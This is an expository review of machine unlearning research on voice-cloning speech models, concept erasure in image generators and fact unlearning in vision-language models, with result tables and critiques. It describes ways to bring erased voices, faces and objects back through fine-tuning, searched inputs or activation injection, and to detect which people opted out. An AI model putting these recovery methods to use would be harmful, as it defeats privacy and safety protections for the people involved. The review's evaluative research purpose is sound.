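| Teacher-guided | 0.164 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.582 |
| Sample-guided | 0.165 | 0.178 | 0.233 | 0.315 |
| Teacher-guided, limiting total change | 0.229 | 0.344 | 0.638 | 0.580 |
| Teacher-guided, training selected weights | 0.154 | 0.482 | 0.553 | 0.548 |
| CORTIS | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.557 |

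The original model scored 0.649 on other voices. Sample-guided unlearning kept the first speaker suppressed, but the model lost about half its general ability to copy voices in the process.

Each round of unlearning also trains the model to keep copying other people's voices. No example in the second round trains it to treat the first speaker differently, so its general ability to copy voices extends to that person again. Kim, Kang and colleagues point out that protecting performance on everything else, the usual remedy for damage in repeated unlearning, brings the forgotten voice back in this case.

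Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, found something similar in image classifiers. After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten images was around 50 per cent, and further training on only the retained images raised it to nearly 100 per cent. A classifier retrained without the forgotten images showed no such recovery, which suggests that unlearning had left information about them in the weights. The same comparison can't be made for voices, because the VoiceBox model retrained without the forgotten speakers can already copy them before any further training.

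CORTIS, the method that Kim, Kang and colleagues propose, protects earlier requests in two ways. It first picks the weights to train. *Fisher information* estimates how strongly a loss depends on each weight, and for request $i$ CORTIS computes, for every weight,

$$s_i=\frac{F_i}{\max(F_R,F_1,\dots,F_{i-1})}$$

where $F_i$ is the weight's importance for forgetting the new speaker, $F_R$ its importance for other voices, and $F_1$ to $F_{i-1}$ its importance for earlier requests. It trains only the 30 per cent of weights with the highest ratios.

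CORTIS then restricts the direction of the changes. It stores the main directions in which earlier requests moved the weights, as the columns of a matrix $U$, and removes any part of a new update $\delta$ that lies along them:

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta-UU^{\top}\delta$$

Suppose a model has two weights, the first request raised only the first weight, and the next update would lower that weight by 0.5 and raise the second by 1. CORTIS cancels the change to the first weight and keeps the change to the second. Without this step, similarity to the first two speakers rose back to 0.334 and 0.397 by the third request, so choosing the weights carefully wasn't enough.

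Over five unlearning requests, similarity to every forgotten speaker stayed below 0.2, but similarity to other voices fell from 0.649 to 0.527 by the end. Each request after the first took about 3.5 hours on two A100 chips, compared with 29 hours for ordinary teacher-guided unlearning.

CORTIS deletes the recordings but keeps numerical summaries made from them, because computing $s_i$ requires the importance scores of every earlier speaker. Kim, Kang and colleagues reject another method, which merges separately unlearned models, partly because it requires storing a model for each person that depends on that person's data. The same objection applies less strongly to CORTIS, because the company still holds something derived from each person's voice, though it reveals much less than a recording.

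### Recognising the people it is supposed to forget

To copy everyone except the people on a list, a model must extract enough from a voice sample to tell who is speaking, or at least whether the speaker is on the list. It seems to retain the ability to copy voices but use it only when the speaker isn't listed. The ideal solution to the teacher-guided loss has exactly this form.

Kim and colleagues tested whether their unlearned model could still copy people who sound like a forgotten speaker. They expected it to "clearly classify forget speakers and remain speakers", and chose samples from other people that scored above 0.40 for similarity to a forgotten speaker, which is unusually high for two different voices. The unlearned model copied these people almost as well as the original did, with a similarity of 0.622 against 0.637. This benefits people who sound like a forgotten speaker, but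 the model should have copied them less well if it had simply lost the ability to produce part of the range of human voices.

The course of training is consistent with the same explanation. Similarity fell for both the forgotten speakers and everyone else within the first tenth of the run, then mostly recovered for everyone else over the rest of training. The model may first have learned to rely less on voice samples in general, and then which speakers' samples it could still use.

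When a speaker was not in the training data, the model had no information from that person's recordings to delete. Kim and colleagues had to train it on the person's speech to make it stop copying them. Fulfilling a request to be forgotten therefore added information about the speaker's voice to the weights.

A text-to-speech model probably doesn't need to learn much to treat forgotten speakers differently. Ok and colleagues found that the early layers of their speech recogniser separated the forgotten speakers from others with more than 80 per cent accuracy, even in the version trained without those speakers. If speech models already separate voices this well, unlearning only has to teach the model a new response to a distinction it already makes.

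In the StyleTTS2 experiments, unlearning did not destroy the model's ability to produce the forgotten voices, at least in its trained parts, because Lertpetchpun and colleagues left unchanged both the network that extracts a speaker's style and the network that generates speech in that style. In VoiceBox, unlearning might have destroyed this ability in a region too small to affect neighbouring voices, but the first speaker's voice came back during training on other people. This is easier to explain if the model had learned an exception that then faded than if it had lost the voice and had to rebuild it without training on it.

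A diversion also reveals who has asked to be forgotten. Anyone with a few seconds of a person's speech can give the recording to the model and hear whether it copies the voice. If it copies other people well but not this one, the person has probably opted out. Changes to an image generator can similarly reveal which concept its developer erased. A model retrained without the person would show no such difference. The disclosure is harmless for most people, but someone who opted out because of a stalker might not want others to be able to check so easily.

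### Attempts to bring the voices back

Kim and colleagues tried to recover the forgotten voices by fine-tuning. With about 15 minutes of audio from each of the ten speakers, similarity to those speakers rose from 0.169 to 0.735, slightly above the original 0.708, while similarity to other voices fell from 0.631 to 0.303. With one minute from each, similarity to the forgotten speakers stayed low, at 0.162, and similarity to other voices fell to 0.226.

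They conclude that the original model can't be restored, and that the first result amounts to building an ordinary speech synthesiser for ten people, which an attacker could do with any other model. That may be right, but they didn't run the same fine-tuning on a control model, so they can't say whether the unlearned model learned the ten voices faster than a model without the skill would have.

The failure with one minute of audio is even harder to interpret. After that training, the model could hardly copy anyone's voice, so it would be expected to fail on the forgotten speakers too. Kim and colleagues don't report whether the original VoiceBox also loses its voice copying when trained on so little speech. If it does, the result would not be evidence about unlearning.

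It is hard to choose a control for speaker unlearning. A VoiceBox model retrained without the ten forgotten speakers can already copy their voices before any fine-tuning, so the denominator of the cost ratio from the opening section would be zero. A model that never learned to copy any voice would be a fair control for removing the whole skill, but speaker unlearning tries to keep that skill. The only models that copy everyone except certain people are those trained to make that exception.

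The other studies do not settle whether someone could deliberately recover a forgotten speaker's voice. Lertpetchpun and colleagues leave this for future work, and Kim, Kang and colleagues assume an honest company and exclude attacks on published weights. The protection in CORTIS works only while the person training the model applies it, so it does not restrict someone who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them in the ordinary way.

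The best evidence about recovery came by accident. In the second round of teacher-guided unlearning, the model regained about 80 per cent of its lost similarity to the first speaker, with no recordings of that person and a fiftieth of the training steps the original model had needed. An ability that returns so easily was suppressed rather than removed.

### Whether an opt-out needs more than a diversion

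People who opt out mostly want to stop strangers from making a company's product speak in their voice. If the company runs the model on its own servers, users can't retrain it, so it makes little difference to those people whether the ability is gone or only diverted. The relevant measure is how often the model still reproduces the voice. By that measure, teacher-guided unlearning on VoiceBox did well for up to ten people at once, and CORTIS did well for five in succession.

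This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it also makes it more important to compare the method with filters. A company with its own servers can check each voice sample against a list before the model processes it. In the StyleTTS2 tests, a filter with perfect knowledge of the list outperformed every trained method at 15 and 100 speakers. The practical filter that Lertpetchpun and colleagues tried did no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.5 at all three list sizes. Similarity for retained speakers fell from 0.87 to about 0.63, the level of a substitute voice, so the filter evidently flagged nearly everyone as being on the list. The researchers had used a standard threshold without adjusting it to the task. A better-tuned filter might do much better, and the company could correct its mistakes without changing the model.

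Training a model to forget a speaker has a clearer advantage over filtering when the developer publishes the weights, because users can delete a filter but not an exception trained into the network. But people often fine-tune published models for harmless purposes, such as adding a language. The results on successive requests suggest that fine-tuning on many voices could revive a forgotten one, even if the user doesn't intend it or know that the list of forgotten speakers exists.

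The methods would also have to handle many more requests. At 3.5 hours each, a thousand requests would take the two chips nearly five months. CORTIS holds the number of protected directions constant to limit the computing resources it needs, so after enough requests it would lose some of the protection for earlier ones. Kim, Kang and colleagues tested only five requests.

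## Image generators trained to forget a concept

*Concept erasure* is unlearning applied to an image generator so that it no longer draws a named object, style or person. Someone who asks for a painting in the style of Van Gogh usually gives the generator only the name, so the look of the style has to come from the model's weights. If an erased face reappears and nobody has shown the model that face again, the information was probably in the weights all along. The speaker experiments didn't allow this inference, because the input to a speech model asked to copy a voice includes a sample of that voice.

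Developers had tried other remedies first. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues note in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) that the first version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, came with a filter for explicit images that users could easily switch off. Its developers then trained version 2.0 on a dataset filtered to exclude them, which took 150,000 hours of computation on graphics chips. On 4,703 test prompts, version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and version 2.0 still produced 417. Either the dataset filter missed many explicit images or the model learned to generate nudity from the images that remained.

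### How a prompt guides the picture

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and the network that removes the noise reads them through its *cross-attention* layers. At every step this network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once without it, and the system exaggerates the difference:

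$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t,t)+\alpha\,[\,\epsilon(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon(x_t,t)\,]$$

Here $x_t$ is the unfinished picture at step $t$, and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. The bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt pushes the picture. MegaTTS3 amplifies a voice sample's influence in the same way.

### Erased Stable Diffusion: training against the concept's direction

The method that Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues propose, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), trains a copy of the model to move away from the concept whenever the prompt names it. Write $\theta^{*}$ for the original weights and $\theta$ for the copy's, and let $d$ be the concept's direction, which is the bracket in the guidance formula computed with the original weights. The loss is

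$$L_{\text{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-g\,\big\|^2,\qquad g=\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\,d$$

The target $g$ takes the original model's prediction without a prompt and subtracts the concept's direction, with a strength of $\eta$. Training needs no pictures, only the concept's name, because the original model supplies both predictions. The aim is to make each picture $x$ less likely the more clearly it shows the concept:

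$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The effect depends on which layers the developer trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, which connect the prompt's words to the image. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and hardly affects other artists' styles. ESD-u trains the remaining layers, which also removes parts of Van Gogh's style from other artists' pictures. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity, which can appear in a picture even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

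*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* claims that its method, ESD, removes concepts "permanently", so that even people with access to the weights can't get around it. The training loss gives weaker grounds for confidence, because it constrains only what the model does when the prompt names the concept. A network that met the target exactly would still have to compute the concept's direction to move against it, much as a speech model has to recognise the speakers it is supposed to forget.

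### Unified Concept Editing: changing what a name refers to

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit the two matrices that each cross-attention layer applies to a text vector. One produces a key, which matches the word to parts of the picture, and the other produces a value, which carries the word's visual content there. UCE replaces each old matrix $W_0$ with the matrix $W$ that minimises

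$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i-W_0c_i^{*}\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j-W_0c_j\|^2$$

$E$ contains the text vectors of the concepts to erase and $P$ those to preserve. Each $c_i^{*}$ is a substitute, such as "art" for an artist's name or an empty prompt for nudity. This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the answer directly:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{E}W_0c_i^{*}c_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}W_0c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

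The edit takes less than a minute. An idealised case shows what it does. If the text vectors all have length 1, lie at right angles to one another and together span the whole space, the second bracket is the identity matrix and the formula becomes

$$W=W_0+\sum_{E}W_0\,(c_i^{*}-c_i)\,c_i^{\top}$$

UCE's new matrix gives the artist's name the same values as "art" and handles every other vector as before. UCE doesn't change the layers that turn these values into an image, so the model keeps its ability to draw in the artist's style.

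Real text vectors overlap, so edits interfere with one another. Gandikota and colleagues measured how well the edited model's pictures matched ordinary captions. The score fell from 31.3 for the original model to 30.1 after they erased 100 artists and 21.1 after they erased 500. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* reports that edits redirecting a concept by name consistently fail to block paraphrases that evoke the concept without naming it.

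### What returned after a few minutes of fine-tuning

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested whether short fine-tuning could undo both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They erased ten objects, including a church, a French horn and a golf ball, and the styles of five painters. They then fine-tuned each resulting model with either a reversed form of ESD's objective or example pictures of the concept. For the objects, they measured how often an image classifier recognised the object in the model's pictures.

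| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reversed training | After example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

The run with example pictures took about four minutes on one graphics card, and the reversed training took about six. The researchers conclude that both methods suppress concepts without removing them.

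The figures show that an erased concept can be recovered with little effort, but not that it was still in the model. Liu and Zhang had no control model, and their test with example pictures used DreamBooth, a technique for teaching a generator a new subject, such as the user's own dog. DreamBooth might have taught the French horn to a model that had never seen one. After ESD had erased the five painters, DreamBooth raised a score for resemblance to their styles from 0.093 to 0.666, three times the original model's 0.219. The return of an old ability can't alone explain a score so far above the original.

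The reversed training seems better suited to the purpose because it uses a model's own predictions as targets. But Liu and Zhang don't make clear whether those predictions came from the erased model or the original. If they came from the original, the erased model was trained to match a model that could still generate the concept.

Some individual results are also odd. The timed runs restored "cassette player", an object the classifier had recognised in only 6.75 per cent of the original model's attempts. UCE had left golf balls recognisable 68.5 per cent of the time, so there was little to restore. Fine-tuning on example pictures then lowered that figure to 15 per cent. These cases matter less for ESD, which had reduced recognition of nine of the ten objects to zero.

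### Concepts that return when nobody is trying to restore them

*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) found that erased concepts can come back during ordinary fine-tuning, an effect it calls *concept resurgence*. The researchers applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned each model on random images from the same domain without the erased concepts. For instance, after erasing 100 celebrities, they fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows how often classifiers found the erased celebrities and objects in pictures generated by version 1.4, before and after this fine-tuning.

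| Method | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after | Objects, before | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The celebrity results are the best evidence in this section that erasure left something behind. Pictures of other people can't teach a model what Jennifer Aniston looks like, and the prompt contains only her name. A control model trained without her presumably still couldn't draw her after the same fine-tuning. With EraseDiff, the recognition rate for erased celebrities rose from zero to 69 per cent, so most of those faces must have stayed in the weights. The object results are a little less clear, because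 a model might learn something about cars from pictures of trucks.

The "unrelated" fine-tuning images showed other members of the same category, so we can't tell from Suriyakumar and colleagues' results whether training on landscapes would bring back a face. The effect was weaker for a fictional character. After the researchers erased Iron Man, he returned in 10 to 37 per cent of test pictures with six of the methods, and never with UCE. With MACE and ten erased celebrities, just 20 training steps were enough for some resurgence.

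After fine-tuning, models sometimes drew erased objects when the prompt asked for something else. One model, with automobiles erased but not aeroplanes, drew an automobile when asked for an aeroplane. Suriyakumar and colleagues saw this with the erasure methods ESD, SDD, MACE and UCE. If a company fine-tunes a published model, its users could see erased content without asking for it.

Their explanation starts from a simplified diffusion model with a single weight matrix. Let $C$ be the set of directions that erasure has cleared and $S$ the set of directions in which fine-tuning pushes the weights. They prove a lower limit on the part of the fine-tuning gradient that falls within $C$:

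$$\|P_C(\nabla L_t)\|\ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

Here $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise at step $t$, and $\gamma$ measures the smallest overlap that any direction in $S$ has with $C$. The paper concludes that some resurgence is inevitable whenever $S$ and $C$ overlap at all.

The experiments are more convincing than the proof, which doesn't support a conclusion that broad. If $S$ has more dimensions than $C$, at least one direction in $S$ is at right angles to $C$, so $\gamma$ is zero and the formula guarantees nothing. Fine-tuning on a few hundred varied pictures after erasing one face may well be such a case. The proof also assumes that erasure left nothing in $C$, so it can't explain how a particular person's face comes back.

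### Avoiding a concept or making it unlikely

UCE does worst in other tests, so its resistance to unrelated fine-tuning does not show that it removes concepts best. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish two mechanisms of erasure. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the prompt no longer steers the model towards the concept, but the model can still draw it. In *destruction-based removal*, the prompt still steers the model towards the concept, but the model is now unlikely to produce it and draws something similar instead.

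Lu and colleagues ran several tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to tell the mechanisms apart, using ten objects and three art styles. In one test, they searched for an input vector that would bring the concept back. In another, the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 steps and the model with the concept erased finished the picture. The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, and its last column gives the model's accuracy on unrelated concepts.

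| Method | Ordinary prompt | Searched input | Picture begun by original | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

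RECE repeats a UCE-style edit to cover inputs that still produce the concept, and STEREO searches for such inputs and trains against them. Task Vector fine-tunes the model to draw the concept more strongly, then moves the weights in the opposite direction.

All seven methods look effective with ordinary prompts. With an input found by search, models edited with UCE and ESD-x draw the erased concept nearly as often as the unedited model, which draws it about 78 per cent of the time. These two methods are also among those that damage other concepts least. Models edited with gradient ascent almost never draw the erased concept in either test, but they also draw everything else less accurately. This general damage can't fully explain the result, because they still draw unrelated concepts correctly about half the time.

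The images a model draws in place of an erased concept are further evidence of whether the concept was removed or only avoided. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the model tends to settle on one consistent substitute as erasure proceeds, whereas with ESD it draws more varied images, like those it makes without a prompt. Lu and colleagues admit that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute. UCE does, for example, because its user chooses the substitute.

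A further test added random noise during generation and kept the picture that best matched the concept. The concept returned in 22 to 31 per cent of cases with UCE and both versions of ESD, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for STEREO and gradient ascent. The ranking was similar, but the noise sometimes brought back a church when the input searches had failed. A test in which models filled in a hidden part of a picture was less useful because the classifier was also given the visible part, and every method scored 62 to 69 per cent.

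These tests have no control model either. The searched input came from textual inversion, which people also use to teach generators new subjects, so some of UCE's 71 per cent might be new learning. The second test supplies a picture that already partly shows the concept. Still, the same tests recovered almost nothing after gradient ascent, so they don't produce the concept in every model.

UCE's two results are compatible. The method changes what a name refers to, and fine-tuning on other people's faces does little to reverse that change. Inputs that reach the drawing layers by another route still produce the person's face. Resistance to unrelated fine-tuning therefore measures how stable the change is, and a stable change can leave the model's ability to draw the person fully intact.

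### Erasure built to survive later training

Suriyakumar and colleagues think UCE resists resurgence because it maps the concept's name directly to a broader one. They found no resurgence when they fine-tuned UCE models with small added matrices instead of changing all the weights, and only a little with full fine-tuning (see the table above). But UCE had barely suppressed unsafe content to begin with. A classifier flagged 64.9 per cent of the test pictures before fine-tuning and 67.0 per cent after it, so the small change is not evidence for the method. Editing a name works less well for a concept like violence, which many different words can bring into a picture.

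Other researchers have designed erasure to resist retraining. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes IMMA, which alters the weights in advance so that unauthorised fine-tuning works badly. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods intended to withstand hostile prompts or later fine-tuning, including Meta-Unlearning, which is meant to stop a model from relearning erased concepts.

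Slow recovery from such a method may reflect an obstacle to training rather than a missing concept, as with the relearning times in the opening section. Researchers could check this by teaching the protected model a subject it has never seen. If that takes as long as relearning the erased subject, the protection may have slowed all learning. If the model learns the new subject much faster, the obstacle is specific to the erased concept, though this wouldn't prove the concept is gone.

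Gradient ascent, Task Vector and STEREO did best in Lu and colleagues' tests, resisting searches for inputs that would bring back the erased concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues didn't include these three methods in their fine-tuning experiments. The methods still need that check, because EraseDiff's models drew none of the erased celebrities until they were fine-tuned on images of other people.

Stronger erasure can also do more damage to other concepts. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* that Stable Diffusion gets worse at drawing people in general as a developer erases more celebrities. Erasing a hundred faces by damaging the features they share will damage every other face too. A diversion can spare those other faces because it leaves the shared features alone.

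### Restoring a concept through the model's activations

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) examine the activations of erased models using *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite another network's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing. They compared the original and erased models on pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as the same scene with a cat or a dog, and picked out about 30 features whose response to the concept had weakened. They then added the original model's response on those features to the erased model's activations during image generation, without changing the weights or the prompts.

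The experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with six erasure methods and 13 concepts. Erasure had worked well enough to test in 67 of the 78 combinations. A concept counted as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than when random features were injected, and if the detector's scores were also significantly higher. Concepts were recovered in 40 of the 67 combinations. Objects and nudity were recovered in 26 of 28 cases, but art styles and copyrighted characters or logos in only 14 of 39.

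The total of 40 is a lenient count because it includes successes under either of two rules for choosing which layers to change. Separately, the rules gave 22 and 37. Shi and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because they made some choices after seeing some of the test results. They then fixed the procedure and generated new pictures for one combination, cats erased with UCE. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures (about 15 per cent) with the chosen features and in none with random features. This was below their threshold for recovery, whereas the better rule had given 76 per cent for the same combination in the exploratory test. Human raters were more favourable, finding a recognisable cat in the right scene in 10 of 20 sampled cat pictures with the chosen features and 1 of 20 with random ones.

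Even a strong recovery would be hard to interpret, because the injected values come from the original model. Shi and colleagues found that these values can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, and left open how much information remained after erasure. Five of their six erasure methods changed only the cross-attention matrices. The rest of the network is the same as in the original model, so it would be expected to generate a cat when given that model's activations for a cat.

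Unlike the other methods, ESD-u changes the drawing layers, and erased objects returned less consistently. Cats returned in 10 per cent of tests and fire hydrants in 18 per cent, while each returned in at least 56 per cent with every other method. But bicycles returned in every test, so changing the drawing layers didn't reliably remove the ability to draw an erased object.

### Reading the erased concept from the changed weights

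Someone who has both the original and the erased model can often tell which concept the developer erased. This is possible for UCE because, in the idealised formula above, the new matrix differs from the old one only in how it maps the text vectors of the erased names.

Deng and colleagues turned this kind of trace into a general test, TRACER, which doesn't need to know the erasure method. It combines the weight changes into a matrix $G$ and asks how much of it a set of words $S$ can explain:

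$$\phi(S)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(P_S\,G\,P_S)}{\mathrm{tr}(G)}$$

$P_S$ projects onto the space spanned by the vectors for those words. TRACER adds the word that explains most of what is left. It estimates the number of erased concepts from the point where no remaining word clearly stands out.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER identified the exact set of erased objects in nearly every trial across 12 erasure methods. Its lowest rate was 94 per cent, both when ESD had erased five concepts and when ConceptPrune had erased ten. It took seconds because it doesn't generate pictures. When ESD had erased a single concept, TRACER found it every time, while a slower approach that compares pictures from the two models found it 82 per cent of the time.

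This doesn't show that the concept is still in the model. The trace is in the difference between two sets of weights, so a complete removal could leave one just as clear. TRACER also identified the erased concept every time for Meta-Unlearning, but that result doesn't measure how well the method prevents relearning. Anyone who can run the comparison already has the original model and can use it to generate the concept without recovering anything.

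Comparing the original model with the edited one is harmful because it reveals who or what the developer wanted to hide. Deng and colleagues give the example of a company that erases a few people's likenesses for privacy. The original model may be able to draw thousands of people, but the comparison identifies the few the company chose to protect. A company could avoid this by keeping the original weights private, but the original weights of most open models are already public.

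### Which results apply to newer models

Nearly all the evidence on recovery comes from old models. Liu and Zhang tested only Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, as did Lu and colleagues. Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested version 2.1, from the same year. Shi and colleagues ran one small trial on a more recent open model, FLUX.1-schnell, using a dog breed, the English springer. Their detector's score reached the cutoff in 11 of 48 pictures with the chosen features and 8 of 48 with random features, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

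The finding that erased concepts can be identified carries over best to other models. TRACER identified every set of erased objects on FLUX.1 and all but a few on Stable Diffusion 3, with two erasure methods tested on each. It did nearly as well on two video generators, where its lowest identification rate was 90 per cent.

According to *FlowErase-OPD* (2026), EraseAnything applies ESD's negative guidance to Flux. Flux learns a velocity that carries noise towards an image, so EraseAnything's loss uses that velocity instead of predicted noise, with extra terms to protect other concepts. The similarity to ESD is a reason to suspect that EraseAnything has the same weakness, but Flux has a different architecture from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a result from that model can't show whether it does.

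*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) erases concepts in the text encoder and reports that the edited encoder also works when plugged into Flux. The Flux network that draws the picture is unchanged, so it must still be able to draw the concept. *VisualErase* (2026) argues that robust erasure has to eliminate the visual paths that lead to a concept as well as the words that trigger it.

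The most useful next test for methods that retrain the drawing network would be to repeat Suriyakumar and colleagues' celebrity experiment on a current model. The experiment uses ordinary fine-tuning on other people's faces rather than an attack, so if the erased face comes back, it is hard to explain as new learning.

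## Vision-language models: facts deleted in text and asked for through images

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Unlike an image generator, which produces a face from a name, it has to name a person from their face or give the year a bridge opened from a photograph. It can often give the same fact when the name is written instead. A developer who trains a model on text until it no longer answers where Taylor Swift was born therefore has to check whether it still answers when shown a photograph of her.

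### How a picture reaches a stored fact

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, describe the usual design in three steps. An image encoder $V$ turns the picture $x_I$ into vectors, a projector $P$ converts them into the kind of vectors that represent words, and a language model $L$ reads them together with the vectors $e_T$ of the written question:

$$e_I=V(x_I),\qquad e_{IT}=P(e_I),\qquad y=L(e_T,e_{IT})$$

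The same language model produces the answer $y$ whether the question names a person or shows a photograph of them. But the vectors for a photograph of Taylor Swift needn't match those for the words "Taylor Swift", so the model may process the two inputs separately until partway through the network, and only then use the same computation to find her birthplace. Unlearning that changes this shared computation blocks the answer for both inputs, while a change at an earlier point blocks it for only one.

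The facts seem to be stored mostly in the language model. Patil, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Sensitive Information in Multimodal LLMs*, deleted answers more effectively by editing the language model's layers than by editing the projector. Models also differ in how they connect image features to the language model. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs: LLaVA-1.5 has a small two-layer projector, InstructBLIP compresses every picture into 32 vectors, and IDEFICS feeds image features in through extra layers spread throughout the language model.

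### Benchmarks built on invented people

Several benchmarks use invented people so that researchers can control exactly what a model learns about them. The researchers fine-tune a model on the invented profiles and then try to make it forget some of them.

In *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) created 500 such profiles with synthetic portraits, and added 153 real celebrities to check for side effects. Each person has seven questions with a picture and seven in text only. A separate test set rewords the questions and shows the portraits in new poses. The model has to forget 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the invented people.

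In one test, LLaVA-1.5 was trained with gradient ascent to forget 5 per cent of a set of invented people. Its multiple-choice accuracy on those people fell by 7.3 points, from 51.7 to 44.4 per cent. Accuracy also fell by 7.0 points on the invented people it was supposed to remember and by 6.2 points on celebrities, so general damage to the model could explain nearly all of the apparent forgetting.

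Liu, Dou and colleagues also compared gradient ascent on text alone with gradient ascent on text and pictures together. Training on both worked better for multiple-choice questions with a picture. Text-only training lowered the model's scores more when it had to write an answer or fill in a blank, even on questions with a picture. However, it also did more to worsen written answers about people the model should have remembered, so this advantage may again come partly from general damage to the model.

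*CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that adds faces to 200 fictitious authors from an older text-only benchmark. It has 3,770 captioned images and 4,000 written questions, and it includes a control model trained only on the authors that the other models were supposed to retain. The table shows a combined score for each model's knowledge of 20 authors selected for unlearning. Two of the score's three components come from image tasks. The model scored 0.35 before unlearning, and the control scored 0.19.

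| Unlearning method | Text only | Images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on "I don't know" | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| LLMU | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| DPO | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| NPO | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

LLMU combines gradient ascent with training on "I don't know" answers. DPO trains the model to prefer such answers to the original ones, while NPO (negative preference optimisation) only makes the original answers less likely. Text-only unlearning raised the score with three of the four methods. NPO reduced it to zero, but this was not a success, because the model's score on the authors it should have remembered also fell to zero.

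Dontsov and colleagues conclude that unlearning text and images together works best. Their figures only partly support this, because DPO did better with images alone. *MMUnlearner* (2025) warns that the visual features models learn from CLEAR can be unstable, which makes unlearning on it unpredictable.

*Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces FIUBench, which pairs 400 synthetic faces with invented addresses, health records and criminal histories, with 20 questions about each. After unlearning, the model should still be able to describe a face but not link it to the private details. A control model was trained only on the 95 per cent of people whose details were to be kept.

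One of its experiments shows how a test that uses only pictures can mislead. Ma and colleagues trained different parts of a small LLaVA model to unlearn 20 faces, then measured the remaining traces with a *membership inference* score, which estimates from a model's confidence whether it was trained on certain data. Training only the projector lowered the score to 12.6, almost the same as the control's 12.3. But the language model's weights hadn't changed, so anything they had stored about those people was still there. The training may only have stopped the model from connecting the faces to those facts. Asking about the same people by name would help check this.

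Benchmarks with invented people also depend on the model having first learned the profiles. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) finds that models often fail to memorise them during the first round of fine-tuning, which leaves little to forget. Before any unlearning in MLLMU-Bench, for instance, LLaVA-1.5 correctly filled in only about 26 per cent of the blanks about the people to be forgotten.

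### The same fact, asked by name and by picture

Real facts avoid that problem if researchers first check that the model knows them. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 250 people, landmarks, organisations and other entities that two families of models recognised from both their names and pictures. Its benchmark, UNLINK-VL, has 11,906 questions about facts to be forgotten. Each comes in two versions that differ only in whether the question names the entity or shows it. The researchers used one picture of each entity for unlearning and a different one for testing.

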